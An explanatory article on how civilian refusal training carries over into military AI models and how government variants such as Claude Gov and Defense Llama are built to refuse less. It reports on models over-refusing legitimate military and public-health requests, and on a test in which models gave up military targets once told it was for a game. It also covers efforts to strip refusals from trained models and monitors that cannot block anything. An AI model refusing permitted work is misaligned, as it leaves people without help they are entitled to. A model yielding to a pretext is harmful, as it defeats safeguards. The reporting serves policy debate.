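# Civilian refusal training in military AI, and the government model versions built to refuse less

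## How civilian safety training reaches military users

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their AI models to decline certain requests, including many about violence and weapons. Armed forces now use the same models, or closely related ones, for work that routinely involves violence and weapons, and the models retain the refusals from their civilian training. Since late 2024, American vendors and defence contractors have responded with government variants, which are versions of a commercial model that they train or configure for government users, usually to refuse less. Vendors, defence officials and researchers disagree about whether to remove the inherited refusals, narrow them, leave them unchanged or design new ones for military use.

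*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published by The Intercept in September 2026, reported that the consumer version of OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. It replied, "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes against specific enemy combatants." Most people would probably want a public chatbot to answer an anonymous stranger that way. But ranking targets is also routine staff work in an air campaign. An officer who typed the same words on duty, with a commander and lawyers to check the result, could expect much the same answer, because the consumer product has little information beyond the wording of the request.

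Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reported tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which about half of the commercial models identified military targets straight away. Almost all did so once the tester claimed that it was for a game. Such inconsistent refusals are a particular problem for military users, because an analyst who asks honestly can be refused an answer that someone willing to lie may get.

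Government users can also run into refusals on subjects other than war. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals from Claude, Anthropic's model. Judge Rita Lin described the episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. She attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for government customers.

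### From predicting text to declining requests

A language model is first trained to predict text. The developer has it guess each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in a very large body of writing. After every guess, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right continuation a little more probable. The writing includes field manuals and histories of guerrilla war, so the model picks up a good deal of military knowledge at this stage, but it doesn't develop a settled habit of declining requests. If a user asks it a question at this point, it may continue with an answer or with five more questions in the same style.

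Safety training comes afterwards, in the stage that turns the predictor into an assistant. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. Its authors work at EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and has a commercial interest in the subject. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests it considers dangerous, pairs each with the reply it wants, typically a polite refusal, and trains the model to produce such replies. In preference tuning, a person or another model compares alternative replies to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers choose the examples very carefully because the model learns mostly from them.

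Refusal training teaches a model to associate broad kinds of content with declining to answer, rather than giving it a list of forbidden questions. The breadth is deliberate, because a refusal tied to the exact wording of the training examples would fail as soon as someone rephrased the question. But the association also covers the question of a sergeant who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs because his job is to find them. His question shares its topic and most of its vocabulary with questions the developer taught the model to decline. It differs in who is asking and why, but a developer that serves the general public usually cannot verify either, so it has good reason to train the model to give little weight to claims about identity or purpose.

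While building their test, FitzGerald and colleagues used one model to sort other models' replies into answers and refusals. It often labeled complete answers as refusals because their violent content triggered its own safety training, which interfered with the sorting. The researchers also weakened a military model's refusals using general prompts unrelated to the armed forces, and its refusals of soldiers' questions fell as well, although the first small reductions on the general prompts left the military ones almost unchanged. One would expect this pattern if civilian and military refusals rest largely on the same learned habit, but the detailed evidence comes from a single model.

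The same researchers distinguish four ways a model can fail to answer a question. In a refusal, the model says it will not answer for reasons of safety or policy. In a deflection, it stays generic or changes the subject without declining or answering. The model may also report that it lacks the information, or return nothing. The answer rate is the share of questions left after excluding all four.

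### Weights, filters and policies

The empty reply suggests that something other than training may be involved. A runtime filter is separate software that blocks requests or replies while a model is in use, without changing the model's weights. The vendor also has a usage policy, a set of written rules on what customers may do with the model, which is usually part of a military customer's contract. Public arguments about military AI often fail to distinguish filters and policies from the weights, although different people control them and changing them takes vastly different amounts of effort.

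Changing a model's weights requires more training, which only someone who holds the weights can do. That is normally the vendor for a closed model such as Claude, but anyone with suitable hardware and some skill can retrain an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must instead train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it for use. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has already deployed. Any refusals in the weights at delivery therefore remain until the next model arrives.

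Filters are much easier to change or remove than a model's core behaviour, which is why FitzGerald and colleagues count empty replies separately. Whoever runs the software controls the filters, and vendors have agreed to quite different terms on this. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, OpenAI committed to supplying its models only through the cloud and to running and updating the filters itself. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

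Changing a usage policy is technically trivial, though sometimes politically very hard, and a policy can change substantially in a short time. In late 2024, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic still prohibited the use of Claude for cyberattacks. By January 2026, Judge Lin noted, the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers permitted offensive cyber operations. The limits that Anthropic kept for Pentagon work were purely contractual. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

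A change in one layer therefore does not necessarily change another. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until about 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Two years after OpenAI dropped the ban, the consumer chatbot still declined the question about drone strikes. A model may also readily do something that the contract forbids, in which case only the customer's good faith, or a filter if there is one, can prevent it.

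The Pentagon's demands cover both how models are trained and how they may be used. Notebookcheck quotes a passage in which the department rejects models with ideological "tuning" and also requires models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Tuning changes a model's weights, while a usage policy is a contractual matter, so a vendor could concede one without changing the other. Agreeing to "all lawful uses", the contract standard that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, would not by itself remove any refusals from the weights. A clause asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" would have gone further, since it described how the models themselves should behave. The Intercept obtained a contract document containing that clause, but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that it was a draft and that the final agreement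 omits the clause.

### How a military product inherits refusals

Military buyers encounter civilian refusals because they mostly start from civilian products. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to four leading AI companies in July 2025, it described its method as a "commercial-first approach" (CDAO, 2025). GenAI.mil, the department's portal for more than three million military members, civilian employees and contractors, also offers approved versions of commercial models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the department's announcement that its edition of ChatGPT "brings a familiar commercial experience" to the platform.

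The best direct comparison suggests that further training on military material adds knowledge without removing a model's refusals. EdgeRunner AI built EdgeRunner 20B by tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for military work. FitzGerald and colleagues then put 221 questions to both models. The original refused 97.0 percent of them and the military version 96.7 percent. Both rates are high because the Army veterans who wrote the questions chose realistic ones that a model was likely to refuse. The similar rates fit how fine-tuning works, since teaching a model the correct answer to a question about logistics has little effect on how it responds to a question about explosives.

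The number of refusals a product inherits presumably depends heavily on its base model. The company's other military model, EdgeRunner Medium, was built from Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and refused only about a third of the same questions. But FitzGerald and colleagues give no score for the original Mistral model, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the base model and how much from EdgeRunner's own training.

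### Three routes to a government variant

A contractor can take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, as Scale AI did when it turned Meta's Llama 3 into Defense Llama. This route gives the contractor the most freedom, because it holds the weights and can run the model on its own or the customer's machines without the original developer's filters. But the result for EdgeRunner 20B suggests that a contractor that wants fewer refusals has to target them specifically.

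The vendor can also make a special version. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which the company said had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The vendor decides which refusals to loosen, and the customer can test the result and ask for changes. Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude in all three layers: it has its own model, a monitor that cannot intervene, and a more permissive usage policy. This is one reason people who argue about Claude Gov can be talking about different things.

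The remaining route is to leave the model unchanged and adjust the filters around it. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified work, and 9to5Google quotes a term under which the company will "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". The Information, a technology news site, first reported the wording. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, described the same commitment in a post that Fortune (2026) reproduced. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

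Adjusting filters is quick, but there is a limit to what it can achieve. When FitzGerald and colleagues put the veterans' questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, about 13 percent of the replies came back empty, presumably because of a filter, and about a third were refusals in words. Lifting the filter could help only with the empty replies, and the model underneath might well refuse some of those questions too. (Google's term also mentions "settings", which is loose enough that it could reach somewhat further than filters.)

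### Timeline

The main dates up to early December 2026:

- November 2024: Meta opens Llama to US national security agencies, and Anthropic offers Claude through the contractor Palantir. By public accounts, Scientific American reports, Claude became the first large language model inside classified systems.
- June 2025: Anthropic announces Claude Gov, which Pentagon users have had since March.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each win a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.
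- December 2025: The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as the first model.
- February and March 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic fall out over usage limits, and OpenAI signs an agreement for classified networks.
- April 2026: Google agrees to classified use of Gemini.
- August 2026: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join GenAI.mil.
- November 2026: Vals AI's tests of commercial models on military targets become public.

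## The view that a military model should not refuse lawful requests

Those who want to remove the inherited refusals base their argument on the work that armed forces do. FitzGerald and colleagues write that "military action is inherently violent" and insist that when a soldier puts a legitimate question to a model, "it must not refuse to answer." A company can train its public chatbot to decline most questions about killing people and lose hardly any customers, but an army cannot do its work without asking such questions.

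Armies also have to study attacks in order to prevent them. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the defence contractor's announcement of its military model, gives the example of a planner who works out how an enemy would attack an American base so that the base can prepare. A model with civilian refusal training is likely to refuse to help him, as it refuses to help the sergeant who asks about roadside bombs.

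Supporters also deny that refusing is the safe choice. Refusing to discuss explosives with an anonymous stranger usually does no harm, they argue, but an officer's task goes ahead whether or not the model helps, and without help he may do it more slowly or with less information. Some academic researchers agree. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on American military law and ethics rules. The models rarely refused, but their refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. There is less evidence for the further claim that delays lead to deaths. It is plausible for a medic or a bomb-disposal team, but neither FitzGerald and colleagues nor Scale AI describes a real operation that a refusal delayed.

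Another argument concerns responsibility. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process down to the people who carry out a mission. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. The memorandum does not mention refusals, but its reasoning easily extends to them. When a vendor trains a model to refuse a request, its employees decide in advance what an officer may get help with. They know nothing about the mission, and the officer and his commander, rather than the employees, will answer for how it turns out.

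### A model built without refusals

In March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues made an engineering proposal based on this view. They want the developer of a military model to control all of its later training and leave out the examples that teach a model to decline military questions, so that there would be no such refusals to remove. They also tried removing refusals from a finished model, but it became less accurate as it answered a larger share of questions, and they consider the method a stopgap.

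Ordinary safety training covers areas such as harassment, sexual material, deceptive content and the disclosure of personal information, and the researchers think many of these protections belong in a military model too. In their words, "only those behaviors that prevent warfighters from conducting a mission should be excluded." They also want developers to keep these models away from children and guard them closely, since a model that is good at military questions would be useful to an enemy.

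That is more moderate than "zero refusals", the goal they name in the same paper, but the line is harder to draw than they suggest. Armies routinely deceive their enemies, and an intelligence analyst may spend a week on one man's personal information. If the needs of the mission are the test, the protections against deception and disclosure would have to be removed for some users and kept for others. The model should presumably still refuse a clerk with access to soldiers' medical files who asks for a colleague's diagnosis. FitzGerald and colleagues do not say who would decide which protections are useful and which are obstructive.

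EdgeRunner AI also stands to gain if buyers accept the argument, because they would then want the kind of model it sells. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) reports that the company works with Special Operations Command and the school that trains Army special forces, and that it is helping the Navy put its software on submarines and warships. The same article repeats a claim that AI agents derived from well-known models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time". The figure appears to come from the most reluctant of 31 public models in the company's refusal test. Veterans designed that test to provoke refusals, and nobody in it was giving orders. The argument for fewer refusals doesn't depend on that number, but a procurement officer who read it in the press would get an exaggerated idea of the problem.

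The company's position on the law has also become vaguer. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, called for models that are reliable in military use "while adhering to applicable laws of armed conflict and rules of engagement". The 2026 paper expresses that condition mainly through the word "legitimate", which the researchers do not define.

It is also too early to say whether the design works. In August 2026 EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model it developed with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center by fine-tuning on Army data. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports up to 37 percent fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks, but it does not give a refusal rate or describe a model that EdgeRunner AI trained from the ground up without refusals.

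### The Hegseth memo

The Department of War (2026) set out its own version of the view in an AI strategy memo, which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Most of the six-page memo is about speed. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he creates a board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo gives no example of what imperfect alignment might do in a planning tool or a weapon.

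Only one paragraph is relevant to refusals. It comes near the end, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and contains the department's demands about ideological tuning and usage policies. Hegseth set a deadline for each. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had 90 days to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a primary criterion for buying models. The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

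The passage does not mention refusals, and a trained refusal doesn't fit neatly under either demand. It is not a usage policy, a model that declines to discuss explosives has told the user nothing false, and its caution is not obviously ideological. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, nevertheless reads the passage as covering technical guardrails and refusal behaviour as well as contract terms. Tillipman concludes that the department does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its vendor's safety policy.

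Her reading is probably right about the intention. Hegseth was blunter in a speech a few days after signing the memo, which the department published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*: "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." He promised to judge models by whether they are accurate, relevant to the mission and free of ideological constraints on lawful use. The request for "minimal refusal rates" in the draft OpenAI contract that The Intercept obtained also supports her reading, as does a draft clause for civilian agencies that Tillipman describes, which would bar refusals based on a vendor's own policies.

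Hegseth's demands may be hard to meet at the same time. A vendor can rewrite its terms or loosen a filter within 30 days of releasing a model, but retraining the model to refuse less may well take longer. Building a military model like the one EdgeRunner AI proposes would take longer still. If the department insists on getting the latest commercial models almost as soon as the public does, those models will probably still have their civilian refusal training, unless vendors prepare a government variant alongside each public release.

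### Defense Llama

Scale AI had tried to solve the problem more than a year before the memo. Dan Tadross, then its head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained why to the trade publication DefenseScoop in November 2024. The company had been testing language models with military commands and at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, approved users on secure networks still got refusals when they asked about war planning. Tadross thought the civilian protections made perfect sense for the general public, but he said an officer told to seek a diplomatic solution in the middle of an exercise would be furious and "slam the laptop closed."

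Scale AI spent about a year adapting Llama 3. It first did supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that combined military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies chosen to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Then it used preference tuning to improve the tone. Tadross thought officers would not trust answers written like social media posts, so the trainers based many examples on the intelligence agencies' style guides. The finished model was for planning operations, studying an adversary's weaknesses and similar work. Scale AI offered it only inside Donovan, its platform for government users.

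DefenseScoop watched Tadross ask Defense Llama and another company's commercial model the same two questions. He first asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered factors such as the target's hardness, its distance from the civilian building and the time available. The other model returned an apology and a suggestion to look elsewhere. Tadross then asked, "What tactics has Iran employed against coalition forces?" Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs about missiles, cyber operations, naval forces and terrorist groups, while the other model refused outright.

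The Iran question is the strongest example for the case against inherited refusals. Anyone who follows the news could answer it in outline, so a refusal protects nobody and makes the model useless to an analyst. But the demonstration was a weak test of Defense Llama. Scale AI used only two questions, and DefenseScoop did not name the other model. If that model was not Llama 3, the comparison could not show how much difference Scale AI's training made.

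Another example, pictured on Scale AI's website, showed a user asking which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while keeping collateral damage low. Defense Llama suggested three bombs of between 500 and 2,000 pounds. The Intercept showed the exchange to people who had done such work, and they thought both the question and the answer were poor. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found technical errors, including a reference to a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States does not have. He added that nobody could give useful advice knowing only that the building was concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said the model "completely fails" to match a weapon to the target while limiting civilian deaths. He said that choosing the bomb is only one part of how the military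 tries to limit those deaths.

Perhaps the most damaging criticism came from N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, who thought that a specialist would hardly ask such a question and that an analyst without specialist knowledge would be less likely to notice the mistakes. The reply also accepted the officer's assumption that the weapon had to be a JDAM. A competent colleague would have asked why, rather than refusing or answering, because the officer needed to hear that he had asked the wrong question.

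Scale AI replied that the image did not represent what the deployed model could do. A spokesperson said it was meant to show that a model customized for defence "can respond to military-focused questions", and she called it ridiculous to treat a hypothetical website example as real output. The company then added a small caption, "for demo purposes only". Her objection is partly reasonable, because an invented answer is weak evidence about the real model, and the answer DefenseScoop saw to a similar question sounds more sensible. But Scale AI had chosen the example to advertise its product's accuracy, and apparently nobody there with the relevant expertise had checked it.

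By early 2026 Scale AI was marketing the product under another name. Its product page as of February, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, offers customized models that still run on Llama 3, which was by then nearly two years old. The page mentions benchmarks that Scale AI wrote to test the models' knowledge of defence subjects and government terminology. Neither this page nor the 2024 announcement includes a refusal rate, and EdgeRunner AI's test did not include Defense Llama, so there is no public figure for how often the model refuses or how far it improves on Llama 3.

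Scale AI's military business has since grown. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had awarded the company a deal worth five times its 2025 contract, for help with sifting data and making decisions. It is unclear how much of that work involves Defense Llama. Scale AI lists Microsoft as the supplier of "state of the art" language models for Thunderforge, a separate military planning programme. Tadross declined in 2024 to name the units using Defense Llama, and it is uncertain whether any still use it.

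### What makes a request lawful

All these versions of the view cover only lawful or legitimate requests, and that condition is much harder to apply than it looks. One question that Johns and colleagues put to models describes a unit that has found a target. An attack would probably kill 15 civilians, and intelligence officers rate the military advantage as significant. American doctrine allows the attack only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to that advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can state this rule, but to apply it someone has to know what the target is, how good the intelligence is and whether the attack could wait.

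An officer who asks for help with a strike plan will seldom type in all the facts that determine whether the strike is lawful, and the model could not check them if he did. The same request may be lawful at night and unlawful the next morning, when the building next door fills with schoolchildren. In practice, then, a model that answers every lawful request has to answer nearly every request from an authorized user and leave the legal judgment to the people around it.

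Supporters could accept this. They might say that commanders and their lawyers have the facts, so a model that cannot tell whether a strike is lawful should not refuse one. This seems a good reply for most requests, but it does not apply to requests that would be unlawful on any facts, such as how to kill prisoners without leaving evidence. Even a perfect answer rate on the test that FitzGerald and colleagues built would not show how a model handles such requests, because the test contains only questions that they consider legitimate. For one of their computer-generated sets, they used a model to find and remove requests for illegal activities.

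The condition also depends on whose reading of the law prevails. Tillipman points out that under an "any lawful use" contract, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and a vendor that disagrees can usually seek a remedy only afterwards. Such disagreements can arise over targeting tools as well as more exotic weapons. Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, argues in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that AI companies' talk of fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the tools they are already helping to build, which select, prioritize and validate targets. People selecting targets can misjudge proportionality without intending to break the law.

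### Answers and correct answers

The argument from the chain of command depends on somebody checking what the model produces. A commander can take full responsibility for an answer only if he or his staff can notice when it is wrong. Yet Tadross told DefenseScoop that he expected tools like Defense Llama to leave fewer people in headquarters, each with access to more data and able to decide faster. Those savings make such a model attractive, but they come partly from cutting staff who would otherwise catch its mistakes. The commander would remain accountable, with fewer people to spot errors such as a plan that relies on a nonexistent bomb.

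Making a model more willing to answer does not make it more knowledgeable. In most of the comparisons that FitzGerald and colleagues ran for their 2025 paper, EdgeRunner 20B did at least as well on military knowledge as GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, yet it refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. A model can also answer readily without knowing the subject, which is harder for a user to notice. An answer rate counts a wrong answer as an answer and an honest admission of ignorance as a failure. For example, one computer-generated question in the EdgeRunner test concerns the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier without identifying the ship, so a model could raise its score by making something up.

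On questions of military law, errors are much more common than refusals. Johns and colleagues gave each model 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, refused none but had the lowest average accuracy, 81.1 percent. Even the two best models got nearly one in twenty questions wrong. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better.

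The refusal rates are low partly because Johns and colleagues reviewed the questions by hand to keep out violent content that might trigger a model's safety training. Soldiers who ask in their own words would get more refusals. Even so, several models misstated the law far more often than they declined to discuss it. Johns and colleagues therefore want developers to train models on military law, including when to refuse, and to have a separate program check the answers and pass doubtful ones to a person.

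## The view that vendors should loosen some refusals and keep fixed limits

Anthropic accepts much of the case against civilian refusals but disagrees with the Pentagon about which limits to keep. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and pointed out that his company was the first to provide custom models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed in negotiations to drop most of its restrictions on Pentagon use but insisted on keeping two bans, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human oversight.

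Vendors train civilian models to refuse mainly because they can't tell a bomb-disposal sergeant from a bomber. The best argument for loosening some refusals is that this reason mostly disappears on a classified network, where the government has already investigated everyone who can log in and can discipline or prosecute people who misuse what they learn. An analyst who gets a refusal there already has the secret document and goes back to doing the work by hand. Since the refusal protects nobody, the vendor may as well train it away.

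But vetting the user doesn't make the model more reliable. An honest officer can give a proper order to a system that then mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. Amodei made a similar point in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Judge Lin recounts that Amodei did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, Anthropic added that it had not developed Claude or Claude Gov for such work.

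Amodei's objection to mass surveillance depends less on reliability than his objection about weapons does. He did worry that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued more broadly that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing rules, so a programme could be lawful and still do serious harm. Anthropic limits its claim about weapons to the present, so a reliable enough model would answer that objection, but a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier and increase the worry about it.

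### Claude Gov

National security agencies were already using Claude Gov when Anthropic announced it in June 2025, and access was limited to people who worked in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models can run in top secret environments. Anthropic used customers' feedback to build the models for work such as strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

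The company claimed that the models refuse less when engaging with classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Most of these improvements are unrelated to refusals. An analyst may find Claude Gov more useful than ordinary Claude just because it understands a dialect better.

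The announcement's claim about refusals was also quite narrow. A model could refuse less often over classification markings and still refuse as often as before over explosives. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* described Claude Gov more broadly as "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context", and its examples included military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. Anthropic may have loosened more refusals in the meantime, or the announcement may have understated the change. The complaint is also one side's case, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress how much it had accommodated the military.

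Anthropic does not appear to have published figures that would settle this. The announcement gives no refusal rate for Claude Gov, or for ordinary Claude on the same requests, and does not mention a separate safety report. Anthropic's description of the model in the complaint and Judge Lin's account of the undisputed facts also give no refusal rates and mention no such report.

Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but that assurance leaves out the results. Safety tests commonly count how often a model declines harmful requests, so a model trained to decline fewer of them should score differently on at least some tests. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic accepted lower scores, changed the pass mark or found the differences trivial. The complaint is even vaguer, describing the testing as "consistent with Anthropic's commitment to responsible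 AI".

The court record contains more information about who controls the model after delivery. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot do this. Anthropic also told a federal appeals court in April that it has no kind of "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

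The Pentagon tests a model before accepting it, using prompts that imitate real work, and compares the replies with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback from them. So the Pentagon, at least, has a fair idea of what Claude Gov refuses.

That customer seems to have been satisfied. Nobody disputes that Anthropic had heard only good things from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage limits. Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". This praise is the best available evidence that a vendor can loosen refusals enough for military users without removing them all, but it is indirect because nobody has published what those users asked.

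The CDC's trouble with the commercial model also supports Anthropic's argument. The refused prompts were presumably about dangerous diseases, which a public health agency has good reasons to ask about. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. But CDC staff had to run into the refusals before anyone fixed them. A vendor that loosens refusals a few at a time will always leave some for users to discover, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a fix.

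Claude Gov is easily confused with Claude for Government, an application Anthropic also sells. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists them as separate products, with Claude Gov as the one for classified environments. Anthropic says on its support pages that Claude for Government runs the latest commercial models, so a civil servant who uses it probably meets much the same trained refusals as the public. Judge Lin writes that an August 2025 agreement would bring Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Because Claude Gov is restricted to classified environments, that agreement may have concerned Claude for Government instead.

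### Exceptions to the usage policy

Anthropic started loosening its written rules for governments before it announced Claude Gov. In 2024, *Expanding access to Claude for government* described exceptions that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. The examples were fairly mild, such as fighting human trafficking or warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's safety framework.

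Later changes went much further. Axios' *Scoop* (October 2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Pentagon use Claude Gov for cyber operations if a human stayed in the loop. Until then, they could use Claude only for tasks like analysing cyber threats. Anthropic also planned to let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyse it, and write war-game scenarios and training material for officers. The company did not comment, but by January 2026 its policy for Pentagon suppliers allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

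Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* now lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and the safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. Those restrictions bar ordinary users from using Claude to design weapons, to write software for targeting or fire control, or for battlefield management.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), an essay by a law professor at Peking University, cites news reports that US Central Command used Claude to help identify targets during the strikes on Iran in March 2026. Anthropic's two remaining limits do not prohibit this use, as long as people decide what to strike.

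Anthropic's limits as a whole have therefore not been entirely fixed. For Pentagon work, the company replaced its ban on malicious cyber operations with permission for offensive ones. It could answer that its models had become more capable and reliable, which is the reason Axios' source gave. But Anthropic told the court that its policy had always contained the two remaining limits, and it kept them even when the Pentagon threatened to cut it off.

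### A classified report, put to both models

Suppose an intelligence analyst pastes a classified report on another country's new anti-ship missile into Claude Gov and asks for a one-page summary. For comparison, imagine that someone pastes the same text into public Claude, which in real life would be a serious security breach.

Public Claude might summarize the report, or it might decline because of the classification markings or the details of the warhead. Only Anthropic's general statements about classified material are on record here, so it is an inference that Claude Gov would summarize this report and that public Claude would be more likely to decline. Even a successful test would not quite prove this because, as Anthropic reminded the court, the same model can respond differently to the same prompt twice.

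The filters are better documented, at least for Claude Gov. Its monitor might give the analyst's prompt a high risk score, but it would not block her summary. It is unclear whether the public product's filters would react to this report, and that may depend on whether the missile's warhead is nuclear or conventional.

Anthropic told the court that its civilian usage policy does not permit the analysis of foreign intelligence, even when the government has collected it lawfully, but that its addendum for government customers does. The analyst may therefore request a summary that a member of the public may not. That exception would not cover a report on an American missile, and it is less clear what would.

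Now suppose a colleague connects Claude Gov to armed drones and has it find and destroy the missile launchers with nobody checking its choices. Anthropic's contract terms prohibit this, but the monitor could not stop it and Anthropic could not see it happening. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model would refuse, because Anthropic has described the limit as a term of use and has not said that it trained Claude Gov to decline such work.

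Putting limits like these in a contract is sensible because a trained refusal responds to what is in the request, and most of what makes the prohibited uses objectionable is elsewhere in the system. A photograph and a request to find the launchers usually don't show whether an officer will review the model's answer or a drone will act on it. Mass surveillance could likewise reach the model as a million ordinary requests, each to summarize one person's messages. Anthropic's fixed limits are therefore hardly refusals. The company has loosened the part of its position that it can build into a model, and it has to trust the customer to observe the rest.

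### A company that sets limits for a state

Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", though at the February meeting he reportedly called the company's worries understandable. On this view, Anthropic should not add its own restrictions to those in the law, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but neither can easily change the terms on which a company sells software.

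The most awkward evidence for Anthropic came from Michael's declaration to the court. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. His alarm is understandable, because an officer under attack would have to wait for a technology executive to answer the phone. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a flat prohibition would have looked less like a veto because it would not have involved the company in any particular operation.

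Anthropic replies that it sets general terms in advance and then leaves operational decisions to the military. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

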